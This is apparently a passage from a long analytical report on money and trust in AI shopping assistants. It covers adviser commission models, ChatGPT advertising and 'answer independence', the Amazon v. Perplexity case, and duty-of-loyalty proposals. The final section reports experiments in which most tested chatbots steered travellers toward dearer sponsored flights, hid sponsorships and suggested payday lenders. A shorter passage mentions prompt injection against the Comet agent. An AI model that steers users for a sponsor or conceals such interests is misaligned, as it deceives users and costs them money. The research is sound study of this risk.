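With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If A pays $5 more and w is $10, the adviser recommends A whenever its chance of being the right product is above 25%, even if B is almost three times as likely to be right. If w is $50, the threshold is 45% and the advice is nearly honest. If w is $5 or less, the adviser recommends A whatever the customer needs. In the earlier steering condition, the expected loss of future profit corresponds to w.

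Competition between sellers can remove the bias. Two sellers with the same costs will offer the same commission, so the difference in the formula disappears, although customers still pay for the commissions through higher prices. If A is cheaper to supply, its seller can afford a higher commission and will win more recommendations. Some of that bias is useful, because an adviser who receives no commission has no reason to take A's lower cost into account. For this reason, according to the paper, caps on commissions can backfire.

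The effect of disclosing commissions depends on whether customers already expect biased advice. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012) separates wary customers, who do, from naive ones, who think the advice is independent. Wary customers will pay less for a product when they suspect a large commission behind the recommendation, which limits what a seller can gain by offering one. Sellers can exploit naive customers with high prices and high commissions, and mandatory disclosure protects these customers. More competition also helps them, but sellers have little reason to teach them to be suspicious. When customers are wary, disclosure can do harm, because sellers who must reveal their commissions tend to cut them, and the cheaper product may then be recommended less often than it should be.

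If every merchant in Instant Checkout paid the same rate, the remaining bias was against shops that paid nothing, which were nearly all the shops on the web. OpenAI disclosed the fee in its announcement, but someone who asks a chatbot for running shoes is unlikely to have read it. Most shoppers were probably closer to Inderst and Ottaviani's naive customers than to their wary ones.

### Advertisements below the answer

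OpenAI set out its advertising principles on 16 January 2026. On 9 February, it began showing advertisements to logged-in adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no advertisements. Free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer daily messages, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

Advertisements appear below the answer with a "sponsored" label. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for ideas for a Mexican dinner party, and an advertisement for a grocery company's hot sauce appears under the recipes. OpenAI said it would not show advertisements to accounts it believes belong to under-18s or in conversations about health, mental health or politics.

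Advertisers write "context hints" that describe the conversations where their product might be relevant, instead of buying keywords as they can on Google. OpenAI's system compares the current conversation with these hints, the advertisement's text and the page it links to. It can also use the user's past chats and reactions to earlier advertisements. A shoe brand might describe people training for a first marathon, but this does not guarantee that its advertisement will appear in any such conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains that, by August, users were to get a choice before personalisation began. For anyone who declined, the system would rely on the topic, a rough location and the type of device.

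One copy of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", much like Google's auctions with quality scores. A later copy omits that sentence, though OpenAI may not have changed the auction. An advertiser who reads only the later copy cannot know whether it is safe to bid the full value of a click. The suit over Amazon's soft reserves centres on the same question.

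At first OpenAI charged by the view, with a default maximum bid of $60 per thousand views, according to The Keyword. In February, news outlets reported a minimum commitment of $200,000. In May OpenAI let businesses buy advertisements through a self-service tool and added the option to pay by the click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. At $60 per thousand views, an advertiser pays $4 a click if 1.5% of views lead to a click.

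The business has spread quickly. The table draws on OpenAI's updates, its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026) for the 63 listed countries. The last two revenue figures come from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

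| Date in 2026 | Where advertisers could reach users | Revenue at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | United States | |
| 11 August | Launches in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea | |
| 31 August | Over 40 countries | $1 billion |
| 24 September | 63 listed countries | Over $1 billion |
| Before the holiday shopping period | | $2 billion |
| Early December, after Cyber Monday | | $3 billion |

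An annual rate is extrapolated from a short period, so one measured around Cyber Monday, the best time of the year for selling advertisements, tends to overstate a full year's revenue. OpenAI's goal was $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). It will almost certainly miss the 2026 goal. Even if it had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from the first day of the test, $2 billion from September and $3 billion throughout December, the year's total would be about $1.3 billion.

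It is less clear whether the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results. OpenAI replied with examples, including an online shop that made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on the advertisements over 28 days. At that rate, a shop that keeps 30% of each sale after paying for the goods would lose 10 cents on every dollar spent on advertising, unless the new customers bought again.

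### An advertisement that talks back

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an advertisement can start a labelled conversation with an agent that a business sponsors, ask it questions, and follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI is testing this with selected US advertisers and says the conversation is separate from the user's original chat and from ChatGPT's own answers (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*).

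The label helps, and a shopper who wants to know whether a shoe comes in a wide fitting may well get a better answer from the brand's agent than from ChatGPT. But the brand has no incentive to have its agent mention that a rival's shoe is wider. Because the shopper is still typing into ChatGPT, they may also extend their trust in ChatGPT's own answers to the brand's agent. OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers, which is harder when the advertiser's agent is part of the conversation.

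### What answer independence covers

OpenAI calls its central commitment answer independence. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) first set it out, stating that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", that ChatGPT optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always separate and clearly labelled.

If OpenAI keeps its word, no brand can pay for a mention in an answer, a higher place in a list or more favourable wording, and OpenAI cannot reward a large advertiser with any of these. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, ran commercials in which a chatbot interrupts its fitness advice to promote insoles. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them dishonest and wrote, "We would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them", according to BestMediaInfo.

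The answer independence commitment covers only advertisements. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The commitment would not stop ChatGPT from favouring Amazon's listings, though there is no evidence that ChatGPT does so. It also would not cover a future fee on Wallet purchases.

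The commitment also doesn't cover how answers affect advertisements, and an independent answer can still help sell a sponsored product. The system picks the advertisement by reading the conversation, so a shopper who has just learned that cushioning matters may then see a sponsored shoe with thick cushioning.

Product design is the hardest part to assess. OpenAI decides how long answers are, whether they name one product or describe several, and how soon to ask another question. Each choice could raise or lower advertising revenue even if advertisers have no influence over it.

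### Why a complete answer can cost money

*Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011), by Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien, concerns an intermediary that knows which of two shops a consumer would prefer and earns money from each shop visit. It may earn more by sending some consumers to the wrong shop first than by sending everyone straight to the right one, because the diverted consumers will then visit both.

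Suppose 100 shoppers use the service, which earns $1 per shop visit. If it sends each one straight to the right shop, it earns $100. If it sends everyone to the wrong shop first, each shopper makes two visits, but some tire of the service and leave. If 60 stay, it earns $120, and diversion is more profitable than honest directions as long as more than 50 stay. Hagiu and Jullien find that an intermediary can also use diversion to influence shops' prices to its own advantage, because a shop that receives visitors who would rather be at its rival sets its prices with them in mind.

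A similar incentive can arise even if ChatGPT never sends anyone to the wrong shop. By the end of August most campaigns paid by the click or used bidding aimed at a later outcome. Suppose that 1% of users click the advertisement below an answer that names the best pair of shoes and where to buy it, and 2% click below an answer that explains what to look for and leaves the choice open. At $4 a click, a thousand complete answers earn $40 and a thousand vague ones earn $80. Neither answer favours a brand. A team that tried both formats and kept the one that earned more would make ChatGPT less useful without breaking the first sentence of the commitment.

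It would break OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for helpfulness. OpenAI also says it puts user trust ahead of revenue and does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. But the pressure will grow. Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year is about $3 for each of OpenAI's billion or so weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. To reach $100 billion with the same number of users, OpenAI would have to earn over thirty times as much from each.

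Before Google sold any advertising, its founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, a result that a search engine would struggle to justify to phone companies that paid it for advertisements. They also observed that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements consumers need to find what they want.

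Google, their own company, is the best test of the warning. It started selling advertisements in 2000 and has kept them formally separate from its organic results, so the crudest version of the prediction did not come true. But the Google Shopping case showed that a company can separate advertisements from answers and still favour its own business in the answers.

### What an outsider could test

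Comparing the brands ChatGPT recommends to free and paid accounts is a weak test, even with identical shopping questions, because the tiers may use different models, which could explain any difference in the answers.

Free users who have turned advertisements off make a better comparison because they are on the same tier as those who see them. If advertising raised the share of answers in which ChatGPT names a brand from 30% to 40%, about 350 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the increase. Detecting a rise to 33% would take about 3,800 from each. But if OpenAI had changed the model for everyone, both groups would get the same biased answers, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

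An advertiser could get around this by switching its campaign on and off on randomly chosen days and counting how often ChatGPT mentions the brand. If mentions rose within days of the spending, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI. If a year of advertising gradually improved a brand's reputation inside the model, the effect would be almost impossible to separate from the ordinary effects of fame. Researchers could also have used the staggered launches by recording answers in Japan or Brazil before August and again afterwards, though a model update in between would spoil the comparison.

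There seems to be no published test of any of these kinds. OpenAI's evidence is about how users react. In March it reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, that users dismissed few advertisements and that relevance was improving. In August it said that these measures had "remained strong". But users who cannot detect a biased answer will not lose trust when they receive one. Internal documents were needed to show what Amazon had done with its auction prices, and the same may be true of any subtle change to ChatGPT's answers.

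### What rivals chose

Anthropic has gone furthest in the other direction. In *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026), it said that Claude would stay free of advertising, including sponsored links beside a conversation and product placements that users had not asked for. It argued that even a separate, labelled advertisement gives the company a reason to keep people talking and look for a chance to sell, which answer independence does not prevent. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gave up less revenue than OpenAI would have. It also wants Claude to make purchases for people at their request, and a fee on those would bring back the problem of commissions.

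In November 2024, Perplexity, an AI search company, began selling sponsored follow-up questions and promised that its own system, not the advertiser, would write the answers. By February 2026 its executives were telling reporters that it was moving away from advertising because people who see advertisements start to doubt the answers. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* notes that Perplexity's early shopping feature, Buy With Pro, was only for paying subscribers.

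Google sells advertisements in AI Overviews and AI Mode, where people expect a search engine. But in December 2025 a senior Google advertising executive said that the Gemini app had no advertisements and that there were no current plans to add any.

Microsoft and Amazon let the assistant introduce the advertisement. Microsoft's Copilot places advertisements below its answer and adds an "ad voice", a sentence explaining how the advertisement relates to the conversation. Amazon told advertisers in 2024 that their advertisements could appear in its shopping chatbot, Rufus, which might write text to accompany them. Both companies label the advertisements, but the persuasive words come from the assistant. OpenAI's design avoids this, except perhaps in Sponsored Agents. Amazon also earns money from the sale itself. Forrester reports that in late 2025 Amazon credited Rufus with raising its annual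 sales by about $10 billion.

The companies with the strictest promises about advertising tend to be those that can most easily do without it, so a promise may last only as long as the business model that supports it. OpenAI once described ChatGPT's product results as "organic and unsponsored". It still says this of the answers, but now sells advertising space below them.

### What the law requires

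Since May 2022, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned outright showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. Sites that let consumers search the offers of different sellers must also explain the main factors behind the ranking and their relative importance. Search engines are exempt from this second requirement but have similar obligations under a separate regulation. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology is used, so a chatbot's answer could well count as a ranking.

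Payment can also be indirect. The preamble to the 2019 law that added the ban gives as examples a higher commission per sale and a seller's agreement to take on extra obligations that specifically lead to a better ranking. Ordinary listing fees do not count. Instant Checkout ran only in the United States, but it would have been hard to classify in Europe. A flat fee for a checkout service looks like an ordinary charge, but it looks more like payment for rank if using the checkout moves a merchant up the list. The classification would probably depend on how much weight the ranking gave to Instant Checkout, which OpenAI never published.

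The United States has no comparable list of banned practices, and the FTC relies on its general power against deceptive conduct. In 2013 it wrote to search companies that they should use labels and visual cues to distinguish paid results clearly from natural ones, and that the same principle applies to newer formats such as voice assistants. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that it sold places in rankings it presented as objective.

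OpenAI's public promise of answer independence has some legal force, because a company that breaks a promise about its product risks a deception case. If OpenAI sold places inside ChatGPT's answers, the FTC could cite that promise as evidence. It would be much harder to bring a case over a vaguer answer that happened to earn more clicks, since no payment would have changed the ranking and there would be nothing to label.

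## Amazon v. Perplexity: may a shopper send another company's agent?

Rules on labels and paid rankings govern what an assistant tells a shopper, but they don't settle whether it may buy from a store that may not want it there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's store. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026 but lost it in August, when an appeals court held that the shopper, not Perplexity, was using Amazon's computers. Amazon has since turned to contract law and to blocking agents itself.

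### How Comet shops inside an Amazon account

Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in July 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional agent that the court calls the Assistant. A user logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant for running shoes under $100. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page, sends it to Perplexity's servers and receives an instruction, such as to open a particular listing. It repeats this on the next page. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, an account of Perplexity's appeal brief, adds that the Assistant cannot log in by itself and needs the user's separate approval for a purchase.

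The companies had already clashed over an earlier product. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer four days before the suit, gives Amazon's account. In 2024, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies agreed on terms. When Amazon detected Comet in August 2025 and blocked it, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block.

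Amazon's main complaint was that Comet disguised itself. Every browser identifies itself to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string, and Comet's looked like Chrome's. Perplexity answers that Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera use much the same string, and that Amazon wanted a distinctive one only so that it could block Comet. The two sides also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after the first block.

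### Who "accesses" the computer

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1984, and on its California counterpart. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, on 9 March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case lost by a company that kept sending messages through Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. By the same reasoning, a shopper's permission could not replace Amazon's. Chesney was uneasy about the result and said at the hearing that "people ought to be allowed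 to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) starts from the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. That word covers people and companies but not the Assistant, however capable, so the court treated the Assistant as a tool and asked who had used it to get in. The Supreme Court had defined access in 2021 as entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the court held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions is not by itself entry. The user therefore accesses Amazon,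 with the Assistant's help.

No earlier case fitted exactly. In *Power Ventures* the court assumed, without discussing it, that the company accessed Facebook. In a 2022 case a district court found no access where a browser extension passively recorded data that Facebook sent to its users, but the Assistant does more than record. The Ninth Circuit therefore relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It also worried that on Amazon's reading, shoppers who switched on the Assistant might be criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access.

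This is persuasive as a reading of a hacking law, and the lawyer and blogger McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had already called the district court's decision "shockingly poor". But the court's distinction has little to do with shopping. OpenAI's Operator agent, launched in January 2025, ran its browser on OpenAI's servers. A shopper who asked Operator for shoes would have got much the same service as a Comet user, but OpenAI's computers would have contacted the shop. The law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, concludes that agents built this way run a greater legal risk. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections with the sites their tools visit.

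Following that advice may reduce users' privacy, because an agent inside a person's browser may be able to see much else the person does there. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports a suit over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works.

### What Amazon can still do

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and to the evidence before it. A court might still find that a company with more control over its agent had accessed the shop's servers. Tort claims remain open, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

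Amazon disputed the court's account of who was accessing Amazon's systems and asked for another hearing, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon, the accusation could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

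A contract claim against Perplexity is complicated because Amazon's Conditions of Use bind its customers. If the customer is the one using the store, the customer is also the one breaking the rule. Amazon could close the accounts of people who use Comet, but it would be punishing its own buyers. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself agreed to the conditions or wrongfully led customers to break them. The accounts that Perplexity managed for Buy with Pro might help show that it agreed, although that arrangement ended before Comet existed.

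Amazon has an encouraging precedent in LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but the district court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended that year with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

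Wilson Sonsini also lists trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with someone's movable property. eBay used it successfully in 2000 against Bidder's Edge, a site that copied auction listings for comparison and sent eBay around 100,000 requests a day. In 2003, in a case between Intel and a former employee, California's highest court required proof that the intruder had damaged the system or impaired its operation. That would be hard to show for Comet, since an agent looking for one pair of shoes probably loads about as many pages as a person.

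Amazon's simplest option is to block the agent. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse, whose users saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Under the August ruling, a shopper who sends Comet to Amazon is probably not helping anyone commit a computer crime, but the ruling does not stop Amazon from blocking agents.

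### What each company has at stake

The head of The Trade Desk, a rival advertising company, estimated that about 90% of Amazon's advertising revenue comes from sponsored listings, which sellers buy because shoppers look at them. An agent can ignore these listings and open the full list of sellers instead of accepting the Featured Offer. It also doesn't make impulse purchases. Perplexity says this is why Amazon sued. Amazon denies it and says its concern was a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw.

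Some of Amazon's conduct supports Perplexity's version. On 25 March 2026, about two weeks after winning the injunction, Amazon began charging US advertisers for clicks on prompts in its AI shopping conversations. Its Buy for Me feature sends an agent to buy from other retailers' websites, often without the retailers' knowledge, and had grown from 65,000 products to over half a million by the spring. According to Perplexity's brief, those products included Perplexity's own merchandise. Amazon argues, reasonably, that a shopping app should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants, but Buy for Me does not seem to follow that principle.

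Amazon has a better argument about false advertising impressions, which are views recorded when no person has seen the advertisement. If Comet looks like Chrome, Amazon cannot reliably tell Comet's page views from a shopper's, and a seller may pay for a click by software that was only checking a price. Amazon says that advertisers do not pay for advertisements shown to automated agents, so it needs to know which visitors are agents. This is a good reason for agents to identify themselves, but not for Amazon to block them, since it could choose not to charge sellers for an identified agent's clicks.

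The court found Amazon's other evidence of harm weak. Amazon said that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and Kaba's letter gives the example that Comet does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The court thought this harm abstract, and found it equally unclear how far people who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame Amazon for a worse shopping experience. On security, Kaba cites researchers who had tricked Comet with phishing emails and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's. Perplexity said that it had fixed the problems. An agent with access to a stored payment card is still a serious target, and a future case with better evidence could come out differently.

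Perplexity presents itself as the defender of consumer choice. In MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, it compares a Comet user on Amazon to a Safari user, whose visit nobody would attribute to Apple. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that Comet can choose products for the user and Safari does not. Perplexity also has commercial reasons to want a place between Amazon and its customers. Comet first came with a $200-a-month subscription but became free in October 2025, so Perplexity needs another way to make money from it. In April 2025 its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said on a podcast that the browser would collect data on what users do outside Perplexity's app, partly to improve advertising. The company has since moved away from advertisements, but it could return to them or charge shops a commission.

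### Block, admit or charge

An example with invented numbers shows why marketplaces make different choices about agents. A marketplace earns a $7.50 commission on a $50 order and another $5 from the advertisements the shopper sees, but a shopper who sends an agent sees no advertisements. If the marketplace blocks agents, some of these shoppers buy in person and the rest shop elsewhere. The agent's provider earns $2 on each order, so it will pay the marketplace at most $2 per order for access. The table shows what the marketplace earns from 100 shoppers who would like to send an agent.

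| Policy | If 80 would return when blocked | If 50 would return when blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block agents | $1,000 | $625 |
| Admit them free | $750 | $750 |
| Admit them for $2 an order | $950 | $950 |

Blocking earns the marketplace more than free entry if more than 60 of the shoppers would return, and more than the fee if more than 76 would. A marketplace with loyal customers and a large advertising business, such as Amazon, therefore has the most reason to block. Walmart has less to lose by admitting agents, because its worldwide advertising revenue was nearly $6.4 billion in its 2026 financial year, less than a tenth of Amazon's. It could also win orders that Amazon turns away.

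The table omits later effects. Letting an agent in may bring a marketplace new customers. But buyers who get used to asking the agent first may stop caring which shop fills the order, and the agent's provider can then demand a commission from the shop. Blocking the agent avoids this, but buyers may come to rely on an agent that never mentions the marketplace. For Amazon, that risk is small while AI assistants supply less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, but it would be larger if the share grew to 20%.

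A fee also affects the advice the shopper gets. If the provider must pay one marketplace $2 an order and another nothing, it saves $2 by sending the order to the second. This is a form of steering in which the provider avoids a cost instead of collecting a commission. The shopper would be no better off if the provider added the $2 to the price of a subscription. The best arrangement for buyers is probably free or uniformly priced entry for agents that identify themselves, which is also the arrangement that gives Amazon the least.

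### What other marketplaces have done

eBay changed its user agreement with effect from 20 February 2026. The agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents" and other software that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. The rule leaves room for approved partners, so eBay can decide later whom to admit and on what terms. It also binds users, which is the kind of rule the Ninth Circuit left open.

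Walmart has taken the opposite position and welcomes outside agents, according to PPC Land, which quotes Walmart executive Daniel Danker as saying the company would "not block things on a speculative or hypothetical concern".

Other shops admit agents through a shared protocol. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. A shop that adopts it lets an agent open a checkout session, change the items or the delivery address, and complete or cancel the order, while the shop stays the seller. In January 2026 Google released the Universal Commerce Protocol, which does a similar job across retailers. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a shop can tell it from an unknown bot.

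A protocol would resolve much of the dispute over Comet's disguise. The shop knows which agent is visiting, can leave the visit out of its advertising statistics, and sends the agent accurate prices instead of making it read a page designed for people. These protocols are open in that any company may use the specification, but a shop can still refuse a particular agent, and an agent's provider can still leave out a particular shop. By Forter's count, agents still place most of their orders through ordinary web pages.

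### Agents that answer to their users

Giving agents a right to enter a company's site would not make them loyal to their users. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar (2025) address both access and loyalty in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They expect agents controlled by the large search, social media and shopping companies to deepen surveillance, lock users in and entrench those companies. They propose "agent advocates" instead, which users would control and which would protect users' autonomy. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that platform companies do not own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

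The last of these would bear directly on Amazon's blocking. But the paper's warning also covers companies trying to unseat the incumbents, such as Perplexity. A Comet user can choose whether to switch the Assistant on but cannot control the servers that determine where it clicks. So even if a court gave Comet a full right to enter Amazon's store, that might not bring agent advocates any closer.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021) argue in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* that companies should owe a legal duty of loyalty to people who trust them with their data, and so should not design tools or use that data in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Lawyers and investment advisers already owe their clients comparable duties. The duty would forbid a shopping agent from recommending a product that gains the buyer $20 over one that gains them $30 because the first product's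 seller pays more. It would also cover conduct that a labelling rule misses, such as asking a question chosen to favour a sponsor or giving a vague answer because it earns more clicks.

The most common objection is cost, since a provider that cannot earn from sellers has to charge buyers. Some evidence comes from the UK, which banned commissions on investment advice to ordinary customers from the end of 2012. A 2016 review by the Treasury and the financial regulator found that mainly wealthier people could afford the advice that remained. This should be less of a problem for software, because one more conversation costs far less than an hour with an adviser. The few dollars a year that OpenAI currently earns from advertising per ChatGPT user would also be easy to replace, but that would change if OpenAI came close to its revenue goal for 2030.

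Liability is harder. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, lets software form a binding contract even if no person has reviewed it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also places the user at the centre of the transaction. A shopper whose agent mistakenly orders six pairs of shoes may therefore have to rely on the shop's returns policy. A duty of loyalty would shift some of that loss to the provider, but an agent can be loyal to its user and still buy the wrong size. Providers that faced liability for every mistake might refuse to handle expensive purchases.

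The duty of loyalty is also hard to apply when sites block agents. An agent that hides its identity may get its user a better price but later lead Amazon to close the user's account. A loyal provider would at least have to tell the user about that risk before sending the agent.

Someone would have to enforce a provider's duty of loyalty to the buyer. Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that online platforms could serve their users loyally while their executives owe duties to shareholders, and thought that calling platforms fiduciaries might even protect them from stronger regulation. With shopping agents, a regulator would also have to decide whether a cheaper shoe or a more durable one was in the buyer's best interest, and the provider might not know that its model was biased. A narrower rule that bars providers from taking money from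 sellers would be easier to enforce, because an auditor can trace payments through a company's accounts. It would not catch a provider that sells its own goods or an agent that stops searching early to save computing power. To catch those, the provider would have to record the offers its agent considered and why it rejected each one, but the reasons a language model gives for a choice are not always the ones that produced it.

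## Experiments in which the assistant favours a sponsor

Buyers would have less need for a duty of loyalty if language models put them first whatever the provider wanted. To test whether models do, researchers can write instructions that name a sponsor, as a provider would, then send the assistant ordinary requests and count how often the sponsor benefits. Most models often favour the sponsor, and people tend to follow the advice without noticing the bias. Measuring how much buyers lose as a result has been much harder.

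### Two flights, one of them sponsored

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each model played a flight-booking assistant. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, said that the company earned extra commission from certain airlines and asked the model to prioritise them, without ordering it to. A traveller then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a much cheaper one from another airline. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a bias towards particular airlines could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of traveller.

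Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the traveller asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and the researchers checked whether the model disclosed the sponsorship. In a third test, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors named in the system prompt were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost.

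| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | about 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | about 69% | up to 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | about 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

A model's score on one test is a poor predictor of its score on another. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most protective of the traveller's money and almost never suggested a payday lender, but it hid the sponsorship nearly every time. When students asked for help with a maths problem, every model solved it, but Grok also promoted a sponsored study service in 47% of its replies, while GPT-5.1 never did.

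The models favoured the sponsor through emphasis and told no detectable lies about price, duration or stopovers. About 95% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the traveller had asked for. Since the researchers chose the sponsors at random, honest descriptions would have favoured the sponsor at most half the time.

### Wealth mattered more than commission

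Models recommended the sponsored flight to travellers who seemed well off 64% of the time, against 49% for those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 74% of the wealthier travellers (for the poorer ones, the paper gives 27% in one place and 0% in another). To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues told the models the traveller's wealth and the commission rate, and fitted this formula:

chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α − β × extra cost ÷ wealth + γ × commission in dollars).

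The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter α is the model's starting tendency to favour the sponsor, β measures how much the traveller's loss counts, and γ measures how much the company's gain counts. Most models responded to the traveller's loss, but far fewer responded consistently to the commission.

In a later run on GPT-3.5, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 78. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of human advisers, the bias grows with the size of the payment, but these assistants respond mainly to the instruction to favour the sponsor. A cap on commissions would therefore have little direct effect on the assistants' recommendations, though it would weaken the provider's reason for writing the instruction.

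The View from the Wing blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the researchers treat the cheapest flight as the best one, when a richer traveller might choose to pay more for Emirates than for British Airways. That may explain part of the gap between rich and poor travellers, but it cannot explain why models preferred whichever airlines the researchers had drawn as sponsors.

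The post is more convincing when it says that the experiment only showed models following instructions and is no evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini steers anyone. OpenAI's promise of answer independence rules out such instructions for advertisers. But a provider that wanted to steer buyers could easily write them, and the instructions in the experiment left the models some discretion. The prompt about payday lenders told models to promote them only when "necessary for the user's benefit", so a model could have obeyed it and left the lenders out.

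### A reproduction, and three ways to get it wrong

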